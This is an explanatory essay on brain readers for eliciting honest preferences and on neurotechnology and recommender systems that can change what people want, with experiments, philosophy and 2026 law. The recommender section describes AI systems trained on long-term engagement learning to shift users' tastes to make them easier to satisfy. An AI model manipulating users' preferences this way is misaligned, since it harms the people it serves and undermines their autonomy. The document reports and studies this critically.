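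One experiment tested whether people would choose to take part. Fifty students played in groups of five with values of $1 or $9, and the computer guessed each value correctly 80% of the time. Anyone who reported $9 always paid $9. Anyone who reported $1 received $3.67 if the computer had also guessed $1 and paid $14.67 if it had guessed $9. Students told the truth 98% of the time when their value was $1 and 88% when it was $9. The six who lied about a value of $9 can't have been avoiding risk, because they chose a gamble that cost $11 on average over a certain payment of $9.

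The students also voted on whether to use the system. All of them voted for it when their value was $9, but 22% voted against it when their value was $1, although an honest report would have earned them a small profit on average. Krajbich had expected loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, to cause such refusals. In a separate gambling task, seven students were loss-averse enough for it to matter, but only two of them voted no, so loss aversion explains few of the 11 refusals. Risk can also distort reports. *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2016) describes earlier findings that people paid by a proper scoring rule often report probabilities too close to one half, and shows that loss aversion can account for this.

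The other experiment is better evidence that the payments themselves make people honest, because the same 30 students played with and without them. Each student had one of 20 possible values, from 1 to 20, and their reports determined how much their group of five spent on a public good. Without signals, they understated their values by 5.5 on average, and the understatement grew over 20 rounds. With signals, each student paid the square of the gap between her report and her signal, minus the average squared gap of the others in her group. The average understatement fell to 0.02, and groups earned 99.95% of the most they could have, compared with 88% without signals.

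The improvement of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the difference between 23% and 93% in the scanner study. The alternative here was a simple rule under which people understated their values but the group still bought some of the good, whereas the alternative in the scanner study had to rule out lying altogether. The signals were also very noisy, with errors of up to 10 in either direction. An honest student could pay a penalty of 0 to 100 in a single round, although she got about 33 back on average.

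Krajbich and colleagues conclude in the 2017 paper that the approach works with many possible values and with most of their participants' attitudes to risk. There seems to have been little follow-up. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed three works citing the paper in March 2025. Cost may be one reason, since brain measurements are expensive. *Neuroeconomics an experimental challenge to the concept of homo economicus*, published by Polytechnique Insights, notes that they make large samples hard to collect. The evidence that the method works with real brain readings still comes mainly from the ten people scanned for the 2009 paper.

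### What a shop could do with the same idea

The mathematics behind this use of brain scans dates from the 1980s, when Crémer and McLean showed that a seller can use what one buyer knows to check what another says. McAfee and Reny extended the result in 1992. For example, if two companies survey the same oil field, their surveys will tend to agree, so the seller can make each company's payment depend on whether its report fits the other's. Krajbich explains that these schemes need the participants to have accurate beliefs about each other, which is seldom realistic. A brain reading avoids that problem because it depends only on the person herself.

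The older work showed that a seller with such a signal could take the buyers' entire expected gain while leaving them willing to buy and with no reason to lie. It wasn't mainly about sharing costs fairly. A film shop could do something close to this with a brain reader that is right 70% of the time. The film is worth 10 to fans like Nora and 5 to other customers, and the shop wants to charge 9 and 4. The shop asks each customer whether she is a fan. If she says yes, she pays 9. If she says no, she pays 0.25 when the reading matches her answer and 12.75 when it doesn't.

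A customer who really isn't a fan pays 4 on average. If Nora pretends not to be one, she pays 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 12.75 = 9, so she gains nothing by lying, and with slightly larger stakes she would lose money. The reader makes honesty her best policy, and the shop keeps an extra 5, because without the reader she could have hidden her interest and got the film for 4.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Three in ten of those who truthfully say they aren't fans pay 12.75 for a film worth 5 to them. Many of them would probably refuse unless they had to commit before the reading. Also, if Nora can turn her reading into noise, pretending costs her 6.5 on average, which makes it worthwhile again.

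### Real tastes

All these experiments assigned people their values. In the scanner study, participants saw a dollar amount on a screen, and the software had to tell large amounts from small ones. It may have learned to recognise a response to big numbers or to the prospect of more money, neither of which would help a council find out who wants a park.

Assigned values also gave the software correct answers to learn from. For real tastes, the nearest substitute is what people say or choose when they have nothing to gain by lying. A designer could collect such answers before announcing that anything depended on them, but the answers would go out of date as tastes changed. People giving later answers would know about the payments and might have something to gain by lying.

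The larger problem is that people can honestly disagree with a brain reader. If the reader measures Nora's first response to the singer who distracts her, its readings will tend to conflict with her honest report that she prefers calm music for work, and she will be fined. Her best strategy is then to report whatever the reader is likely to find, even when it isn't what she wants. A fine for disagreeing with the reader therefore encourages honesty only when the reader measures what people want.

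Brain readers are also likely to work better on some people than others. Suppose a group sets the fine at 20, and the reader is right 90% of the time about Omar and 60% about Nora. If both are honest, he pays 2 on average and she pays 8. An equal refund of 5 leaves him 3 ahead and her 3 behind, only because her brain is harder to read. A designer could adjust the payments to correct for this, but would have to measure the reader's accuracy separately for each person.

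### Scanning people who would rather not take part

Scanning a whole city would be impractical, so Krajbich suggests scanning a few people at random and raising the payments in proportion. If the group scans one person in ten, a fine of 20 becomes 200. Each person's average payment stays the same, but an honest person who is scanned and misread loses ten times as much.

Rangel, who led the 2009 study, has imagined replacing a vote on a new road with brain scans of a random sample of the people who would benefit. If the scans are right 60% of the time, both for people who want the road and for people who don't, the share of positive readings is 40% plus a fifth of the share of people who want it. If 46% of the readings are positive, about 30% of people want the road. But a small bias in the readings would cause a large error, because each extra percentage point of positive readings adds five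 points to the estimate. If people in the sample didn't have to report anything or pay fines, those who wanted the road would also have nothing to lose by trying to look keen.

In the Caltech announcement, the scanning is "entirely voluntary", and Rangel says that the arrangement hurts nobody. A government that made scanning compulsory could drop the requirement that people expect to gain from taking part, but it would then have less need for a scanner. Economists already have rules that are efficient and balance the budget without brain readings when members can't opt out, provided that each member finds honesty best when she expects the others to be honest. Brain readings are most useful when people are free to refuse, but then people who place a low value on the good, or who strongly dislike risk or being scanned, may refuse.

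## What if the interface can change the preference it reads?

At best, a brain reader lets a service learn what Nora wants. Other devices act on the brain, and a service that had both kinds of device could change what she wants and then read the result. She would report her new preference honestly, and the reading would match her report.

Researchers have so far shown only parts of this, mostly in small experiments that changed something close to a preference. Suppose Nora prefers punk to country. A device changes that preference if it makes country appeal to her more than punk does. If it lifts her mood, both genres may sound better to her, but she still prefers punk. If it makes her impulsive, she may play whatever comes up first without liking it any more than before.

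### Faces that people came to like

The clearest change in liking comes from a neurofeedback experiment. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, had 24 people rate 400 faces from 1 to 10. They then scanned each person with fMRI during a second round of ratings and trained a decoder to estimate the ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a long fold near the middle of the brain. For each person, they chose 15 faces with neutral ratings to use in the neurofeedback and another 15 to leave out.

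Over three days, participants looked at the first 15 faces and tried to make a green disk grow by regulating their brain activity in any way they could. A bigger disk earned them more money. For half of them, the disk grew when the decoder estimated that they liked the face more, and for the other half, when it estimated that they liked it less. Nobody told them what the disk measured.

Twenty minutes after the last session, the first group rated the faces higher than before and the second group rated them lower. Both effects were large, with an average rise of about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes and an average fall of about 1.0 times. Ratings of the other 15 faces did not change significantly in either group, so a general shift in mood can't explain the result. Six more people who saw the faces without neurofeedback didn't change their ratings significantly either,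 although a small effect could easily go undetected with only six people.

People whose brain activity shifted more also changed their ratings more (a correlation of 0.78, or 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference between the groups). The money doesn't seem to have caused the change, because both groups earned about the same and one came to like the faces less.

These participants changed their own preferences without knowing it, unlike someone who practises with neurofeedback to fool a brain reader. They thought they were enlarging a disk. In interviews afterwards, none of them guessed the experiment's purpose, and when the researchers explained it, they guessed which group they had been in no better than chance.

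The experiment took days of scanning and changed people's opinions of faces they had felt neutral about. The researchers measured ratings, not choices with consequences, and did not test whether the change lasted beyond that first check.

### A taste that came and went with a battery

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a stronger change in a man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For years afterwards he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulator ran down or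 turned off by accident, he ignored Cash and returned to his old favourites.

This looks like a real change of preference, since one kind of music displaced another. But the stimulation also changed much else about him. His score on a standard scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). His depression eased, and he felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II". Mantione and colleagues consider whether Cash's songs simply suited this new image of himself. They think a new compulsion is less likely, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before playing it and was not distressed when he couldn't.

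The return of his old taste suggests that the stimulation was responsible, but it doesn't show how. His confidence may have faded at the same times, and the Rolling Stones may have suited his old self better. Doctors could have tested this by asking him to choose between records while they switched the stimulator on and off without telling him, but the report doesn't describe such a test.

A woman treated in the same brain region for the same disorder stopped smoking and lost a lot of weight, according to *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. Her doctors could not tell whether the stimulation had caused either change directly.

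### Turning enjoyment up and down

Magnetic pulses can influence the reward system from outside the skull. In *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre (2017) aimed them at a brain region behind the left side of the forehead that has connections to the reward system. Each participant attended three sessions, one with a pattern of pulses that excites this pathway, one with a pattern that inhibits it, and one with sham stimulation. In each session, they heard five of their favourite songs and ten recent chart songs, and held down buttons to rate their pleasure. They could also bid up to $2 of their own money for a copy of each chart song.

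Compared with the sham, the excitatory pulses increased the pleasure people reported, their arousal as measured from the skin, and the amounts they bid, while the inhibitory pulses reduced all three. Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues (2021) again raised and lowered reported pleasure and motivation in a follow-up with 17 people, *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS*. But *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* (2022), which used a weak electric current on the same region, reported a null result.

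The bids cost participants money, so they are evidence that the pulses did more than change how people used a rating scale. But the pulses seem to have raised or lowered enjoyment of music in general, and someone who enjoys every song a little more may still rank them in the same order. A shop that could raise the most Nora would pay for a song from $1 to $2 might not need to change which song she likes best.

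### Ultrasound aimed at reward

Focused ultrasound can reach the nucleus accumbens without surgery. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) applied it for 80 seconds to 26 healthy adults, who then played a game in a scanner. Players chose between symbols with different probabilities of reward, and the best symbol changed every 25 rounds. After the ultrasound, people were more likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded than after a sham session (Cohen's d = 0.53, a medium effect). They also learned faster from rewards (d = 0.59). The first effect was significant about 28 and 35 minutes after the ultrasound but not at 15 or 48 minutes, and the researchers did not correct these results for running four tests.

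The ultrasound changed how people learned from rewards. Because the symbols had no appeal of their own, the experiment doesn't show that the ultrasound also changed what people liked. Participants even went back to poor symbols that had happened to bring a reward. Someone in that state might replay whatever had just pleased her, and a recommender would record a strong taste that she didn't have.

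The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Three patients with electrodes in the same region became less responsive to rewards when their stimulators were on. All three had received the implants for anorexia, and they were more responsive than healthy people when the stimulators were off. Electrical and ultrasonic stimulation may also have opposite effects on nerve cells.

Ultrasound aimed at other parts of the brain may change choices in a different way. Radboud University describes a 2026 experiment in which stimulating the frontal eye fields, which help direct gaze, rapidly altered people's choices. People tend to choose what they are looking at, so a device could change what Nora picks without changing how much she likes anything.

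The longest-lasting results concern craving. *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* (2025) reports on eight people with severe opioid addiction who received 20 minutes of ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens on both sides. Their median craving when shown reminders of drugs fell from 6.9 out of 10 before the treatment to 0.6 ninety days after it, and five of them took no drugs in that time. But all eight knew they were receiving the treatment, and there was no comparison group. Trials with a sham treatment are still pending, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a 2026 handbook chapter.

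A patient who loses a craving may still remember the drug as pleasant. She may also have wanted to lose the craving all along, in which case the treatment brought her impulses into line with that preference. Yoo, Ewell and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound to reverse rats' learned preference for the place where they had received fentanyl (*Transcranial focused ultrasound to nucleus accumbens reverses fentanyl-induced conditioned place preference*). However, the rats couldn't report whether they had stopped craving the drug or stopped liking it.

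Changes in mood may not last as long. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* describes a randomised trial with 19 people in which ultrasound to a different region reduced symptoms of depression at 24 hours (d = −1.08) but not at seven days. A preference measured on the first day might therefore partly reflect a mood that lasts less than a week.

Safety is a further obstacle to any consumer product. Komarnyckyj, Sherpa and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder*, report that ultrasound caused brain injuries, including tiny bleeds, in a participant in one opioid addiction trial who received more of it than expert guidelines consider low-risk. They say that the group that ran that trial had used equivalent intensities in its earlier trials on the nucleus accumbens, which therefore should not be called low-intensity. When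 they wrote, no regulator had approved low-intensity ultrasound for psychiatric treatment, although they found 11 registered trials for addiction.

### Do recommender systems already change tastes?

A recommender may change preferences without a brain-computer interface, but this is hard to show. After a week of country recommendations, Nora may play more country because it is in front of her, or because she takes a recommendation as evidence that a song is good. Neither requires a change in taste. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues ran a field experiment on the film site MovieLens and found that recommending a film increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. Recommendations changed people's beliefs about films they hadn't seen, so at least part of the effect came from information.

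Misleading information can also change people's preferences. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018) gave songs random star ratings and presented the ratings as recommendations. People were willing to pay more for songs with more stars. A service that treated those payments as evidence of taste would partly be measuring the effect of its own ratings.

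*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models how recommendations could change people's tastes. It assumes that people drift towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Suppose Nora's taste is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for punk and the second for ballads, and the service plays her a pure punk song at (1, 0). Her affinity for it is 0.8. With a step size of one half, the model adds 0.4 to her first number, giving (1.2, 0.6), and then rescales the pair to its original length, giving (0.89, 0.45). A second punk song takes her to (0.95, 0.32). A service updates its estimate of Nora by a similar rule, but here her taste itself is changing, and if the service recommends only punk, its predictions will become more accurate.

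Software could also learn to cause such changes because they increase the enjoyment it is trained to maximise. Suppose Nora enjoys 80% of punk songs, so she would enjoy eight out of ten on average. She enjoys only half the pop songs she hears at first, but after three of them she would enjoy 95%. Out of ten pop songs, she would therefore enjoy an average of 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.95 = 8.15. A system that maximises her enjoyment of the next song would play punk, while one that plans ten songs ahead would play pop and change her taste.

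*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement had an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Penalising shifts beyond those the researchers defined as safe, such as changes that would have happened without the system's interference, reduced the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what an optimising system might do if people's tastes respond as the model assumes.

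The largest field experiments measure political attitudes, not tastes in music or films. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

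Newer experiments on X have found that changing people's feeds can change their political attitudes. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show 1,256 people more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days. This changed their warmth towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

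Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these activists after it was turned off. This could help explain why the Facebook experiment found so little, since its participants had spent years with the algorithm before the researchers removed it.

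An opinion about a political party isn't quite a preference for a product, and people may change it because they have learned something. Still, the X experiments make it hard to argue that feeds only reflect what their users want. The evidence for lasting changes in taste is much weaker. A study of such changes would have to measure how much people enjoy songs outside the service, using songs that neither group had heard before.

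### When an honest answer no longer helps

Nora has a free evening, and a service will book her a punk concert (A) or a country concert (B), whichever she says she values more. Before it asks, something changes her preferences:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 4 |
| After the change | 2 | 9 |

Nora honestly asks for B. She loses 6 by her earlier preferences, because she gets a concert worth 4 instead of one worth 10, but she gains 7 by her later preferences. Her report doesn't show which figure to use, and a perfect brain reader would only produce the same report.

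The gain of 7 also doesn't show that the change was good for her, because it compares the two concerts only by her later tastes. If the service had left her alone, she would have gone to A and valued it at 10, whereas now she goes to B and values it at 9. If the numbers mean the same thing before and after the change, which is debatable, she has lost 1.

An incentive-compatible rule takes people's preferences as given, so it doesn't protect them from someone who can change those preferences. If the service earns more from country concerts, it could make everyone prefer country, use such a rule, check every answer with an accurate reader, and still send everyone to a country concert. Nora's honest answers would even make this easier, because the service would learn at once whether the change had worked.

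Lying might help her in principle. If she remembered that she used to love punk and trusted that earlier judgement, she could claim to want A. But she no longer wants A, so she would have to act against her present wishes to protect her earlier ones.

### Which preferences should count?

One advantage of judging by the earlier preferences is that the service didn't create them. Carroll and colleagues' proposed safe shifts are a more flexible version of the same idea, because they allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Under a strict version, a music course that taught Nora to love jazz would count as harmful, and a recovered addict's old craving would count against the treatment that removed it.

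One reason to judge the result by the later preferences is that they belong to the person who lives with it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue for judging outcomes by how people experience them, and Nora will hear the concert with the tastes she has that evening. But this standard could justify any use of a sufficiently powerful device. A company could use one to make its customers love whatever it had in stock, then cite their pleasure as justification.

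Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person choosing for herself should give some weight to her past, present and future values. With equal weight on Nora's earlier and later preferences, A scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and B scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5, so B wins. If the earlier preferences get more than about 54% of the weight, A wins. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and it shouldn't be a company that could alter preferences.

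Others would ask what Nora endorses on reflection. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. This distinction works well for addiction, since many addicts wish they didn't have the craving, but less well for the Johnny Cash fan. He was delighted with his new taste and regarded himself as an improved version of the old Mr. B., but the stimulation had given him both the taste and the confidence with which he approved of it. When the stimulator was off, he went back to the Rolling Stones without any sign of missing Cash. If asked to reflect, he would probably have given a different answer in each state.

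In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster describes adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A viewer might similarly stop wanting long documentaries because her feed never offers any. Elster argues that satisfying an adaptive preference is a poor measure of how well a society treats people, because the lack of options produced the preference. He contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning, in which a person sets out to change her own desires, as the viewer would if she trained herself to enjoy long documentaries.

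One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option becomes available. Researchers could often test for this with a narrow feed by offering the viewer documentaries and seeing whether her interest returned. The test works poorly for a device. The Johnny Cash fan could have played the Rolling Stones at any time, and having that option didn't bring his old taste back. Many adaptive preferences are also healthy. Someone who can no longer run may be better off because she came to prefer swimming, even though she didn't plan it.

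Engineers seldom say which of these standards they are using. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. If a recommendation is good because it satisfies preferences, a system that changes preferences partly sets the standard by which it is judged. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome for people whose preferences change. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful systems.

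Asking for informed agreement before the change avoids some of these difficulties, because the person decides before the device can affect her judgement. This requirement would allow the music course and the addiction treatment but not a secret shift towards country music. She may still misjudge what life with the new taste will be like. People can also agree without being told everything relevant. Participants in the face experiment consented to take part, but the researchers hid its aim because knowing it could have influenced their ratings.

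### Altering yourself to get a better deal

Nora could also change her own preferences to gain an advantage. Suppose the film shop, which charges fans 9 and everyone else 4, has a perfect brain reader. The film is worth 10 to her, and she finds a way to dull her interest until the film is worth 5.

| What Nora does | Price | Value when she watches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains a fan | 9 | 10 | 1 |
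| Dulls her interest for good | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dulls it until she has paid | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Judged by her later preferences, she gains nothing from a permanent change, because she pays 5 less for a film she enjoys 5 less. A temporary change gains her as much as a successful lie would. If she became completely indifferent, she wouldn't want the film even at 4, so to get it she would have to follow a plan she had made beforehand or let an agent buy it for her.

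She tells the shop the truth, and the reader confirms it. She isn't guileful, because guile requires misstating a preference, but the shop loses exactly as much as if she had lied. Neither a more accurate reader nor a fine for answers that differ from the reading would help the shop.

Schelling analysed a similar advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer and $10,000 to the seller. If the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, he would lose money by paying $16,001. The seller does better to accept $16,000 than to lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse, provided the seller can see he has done so.

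Nora's altered taste serves the same purpose as the bet, and the brain reader lets the shop see it. Without the reader, the shop could dismiss her lack of interest as a bargaining trick. A better reader therefore makes changing her taste more effective and ordinary lying less effective.

Parfit (1984) takes the idea further in *Reasons and Persons*, with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Like Nora, he benefits from briefly having different motives, and he needs the other side to notice the change.

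The strategy can fail when both sides use it. Suppose a guitar is worth 10 to Nora and 2 to its owner, so a sale would create a gain of 8. She dulls her interest until she will pay at most 5, while he makes himself so fond of the guitar that he won't accept less than 7. Both report their new preferences honestly and the readings match their reports, but they don't trade. Schelling pointed out that bargainers who commit themselves to incompatible demands can deadlock in the same way.

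A shop could respond by using older readings or waiting until Nora's interest returned. It might also treat a sudden loss of interest just before a purchase as suspicious, but then it would charge some people more because they had really changed their minds. No experiment here shows that people can weaken a preference at will and restore it after paying. The Johnny Cash case is the closest example of a preference that could be switched on and off, and it required brain surgery. Anyone can try the milder method of thinking about a film's weak plot while shopping to reduce their interest in it.

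### What the law covers in 2026

Most of the new rules on brain devices concern the data they collect, and fewer deal with changing what a person wants.

| Rule | Reading the brain | Altering preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, amended in 2021 | Protects brain activity and information from it | Protects mental integrity in general terms |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology, 2025 | Covered, but not binding | Covered, but not binding |
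| Privacy laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Treat neural data as sensitive | No direct rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans some emotion recognition at work and in education | Bans some harmful manipulation |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No general rule on neural data | Regulates electrical and magnetic brain stimulation, even for non-medical uses |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's protection in 2023, when it ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The case was about reading brain data, so it doesn't settle how the court would treat a device that changed someone's tastes. UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation in November 2025. It covers technology that measures or modulates the nervous system, but governments have to turn it into law.

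The American state laws differ in how they affect recommenders. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so a music service that used a headset just to guess Nora's taste might not be covered. California's definition doesn't require that the data be used for identification, but it excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. If a service works out from clicks that someone likes punk, that isn't neural data, even if a brain reading would have revealed the same thing. Connecticut's rule took effect in July 2026.

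The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about altered preferences. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if these appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's explanatory text mentions machine-brain interfaces. The ban applies only if the person made a decision she would not otherwise have made, which in effect means comparing her with how she would have been without the technique. Nora's country concert would probably meet that condition, but a worse evening out is hard to describe as significant harm.

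The EU's medical device rules apply, without any proof of manipulation, to equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to modify brain activity, even if it is sold for enjoyment or self-improvement. That description doesn't include ultrasound, so an ultrasound headset sold without any medical claims might fall outside this part of the rules.
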